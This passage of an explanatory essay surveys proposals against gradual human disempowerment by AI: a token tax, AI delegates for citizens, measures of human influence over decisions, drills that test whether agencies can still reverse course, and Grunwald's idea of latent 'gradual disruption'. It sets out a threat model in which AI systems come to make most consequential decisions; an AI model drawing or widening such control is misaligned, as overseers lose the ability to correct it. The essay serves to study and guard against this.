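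The tax also doesn't clearly keep a government dependent on its citizens. The government needs them as customers, because people without money buy less AI, but it could be the source of that money. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after people. That timing makes sense, but a future government without that incentive could keep the tax and spend the revenue on its police. How the government spends the revenue matters more. A fund that paid for trained clerks, independent auditors and legal help for claimants would directly preserve the ability to change course.

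No country appears to have introduced a token tax. The nearest precedent is from South Korea, which in 2017 reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation. People often call this the first robot tax, though it was not a new tax.

Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen people's influence directly. They suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, and rules that keep AI-written laws and official documents understandable. Such rules are especially useful for reversing course, since legislators can't sensibly amend a law they don't understand. They also suggest using prediction markets, in which people bet on what would happen if the government adopted a policy, to warn voters of harmful changes in time to prevent them.

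Kulveit and colleagues' most unusual proposal is to give people AI delegates that faithfully represent their interests and can keep up with other AI systems. People have begun to try this informally, for example by using AI to write claims in German social courts. A delegate might have found the false payroll report in the rent case within minutes. But if everyone needs a delegate to deal with the government, people become dependent on the companies that supply them, and understaffed offices have to automate more to answer the delegates. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

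### Measuring influence

A government has to notice a loss of human influence before it can limit it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much money AI systems spend without supervision, what fraction of major corporate decisions they make, and AI's share of GDP as distinct from the shares of labour and capital. For politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces, as well as how much democratic procedures still affect outcomes and how complex legislation is. Complexity is a poor indicator by itself, because tax codes were already hard to understand before AI. Statistical offices already publish labour's share of income, but most of the other figures would require companies and ministries to report decisions they don't currently count.

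Sienicki and Sienicki represent human influence over consequential decisions as a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). They present the number as a way to organise thinking, and give no method for calculating it and no threshold below which a society is in danger.

Even with a method, a single number could hide what matters most. It could be 0.5 whether everyone had moderate influence or half the population had full influence and the other half had none. Suppose a government averages four scores, for oversight, appeals, the ability to replace a supplier and fallback capacity, and each is 0.8. If the first three rise to 1.0 over ten years while fallback capacity falls to 0.2, the average is still 0.8, although the country can no longer manage without its machines. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves suggest that separate measures may be more informative.

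They also distinguish how much influence people have now from the probability that people will avoid losing it permanently. A country under emergency rule might score very low on present influence this year and recover after the next election, while a prosperous country that has dismissed its last experienced clerks might score well because nobody has needed them yet. Measuring present influence cannot show that a loss is permanent, because permanence depends on what people could still do to restore their influence.

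It is more practical to test the means of restoring human influence. An auditor could plant a harmless fault and record whether anyone found it in time and then stopped it. Parliament could change a minor rule every year and measure how many days each agency's systems took to follow it. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that results from local incidents don't show how well a civilisation would recover from a catastrophe. But an agency whose systems take a year to follow a minor rule change already has a problem, even if it scores well for human influence.

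### Acting before the evidence is complete

Measurements may still come too late if people do nothing until the results are alarming. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who heads the German parliament's office of technology assessment, compares some social changes to metal fatigue in *Artificial Intelligence: Responsible Innovation in the Face of Potential Gradual Disruptions* (2025). A bridge can carry traffic normally for decades while its steel weakens, then collapse without warning, as one did in Dresden in 2024. Grunwald calls this kind of process a gradual disruption.

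Grunwald argues that total dependence on a technology is already a "latent disruption", even while everything works. For example, card payments began as an additional choice, but if cash disappears, nobody will be able to shop when the network fails. He doesn't think technology alone causes this dependence. People like convenience, businesses save money, and officials are glad to have algorithms read long files for them. He believes modern societies probably became completely dependent on digital infrastructure long ago. That may be an overstatement, since people can still restore many services by hand.

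He also worries that systems trained on past data will keep repeating past practices. This could make it harder for a society to change course even when the machines follow instructions. If voters chose a much more generous benefits policy, a model trained on twenty years of strict decisions would have no examples of what they wanted. Clerks would have to decide cases themselves before the model could learn the new policy, so the agency would still need people able to do that work.

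Gradual changes are easiest to stop early on, when they are also hardest to detect. Grunwald rejects waiting for certainty, because a society may pass a point of no return in the meantime. But he also says that mere suspicion doesn't justify giving a danger high priority, even if the outcome would be disastrous. He leaves open how much evidence would justify research or preventive action. The answer should depend partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Weak evidence is enough to justify keeping paper records, running drills or setting an expiry date, since a government can easily abandon these precautions. A permanent ban on AI in hospitals would need far better evidence, because it could lead to deaths if the fear proved mistaken.

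Responsible innovation, as Grunwald uses the term, means looking for such effects while people can still change a technology and how they use it. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to look for such effects early, but closed it in 1995 to save money. The German parliament still has a similar office. Norway has acted on the danger in Grunwald's cash example. In 2024, when most Norwegians rarely used cash, the country strengthened customers' right to pay with it in shops, partly so that people could still buy food if digital payments failed.
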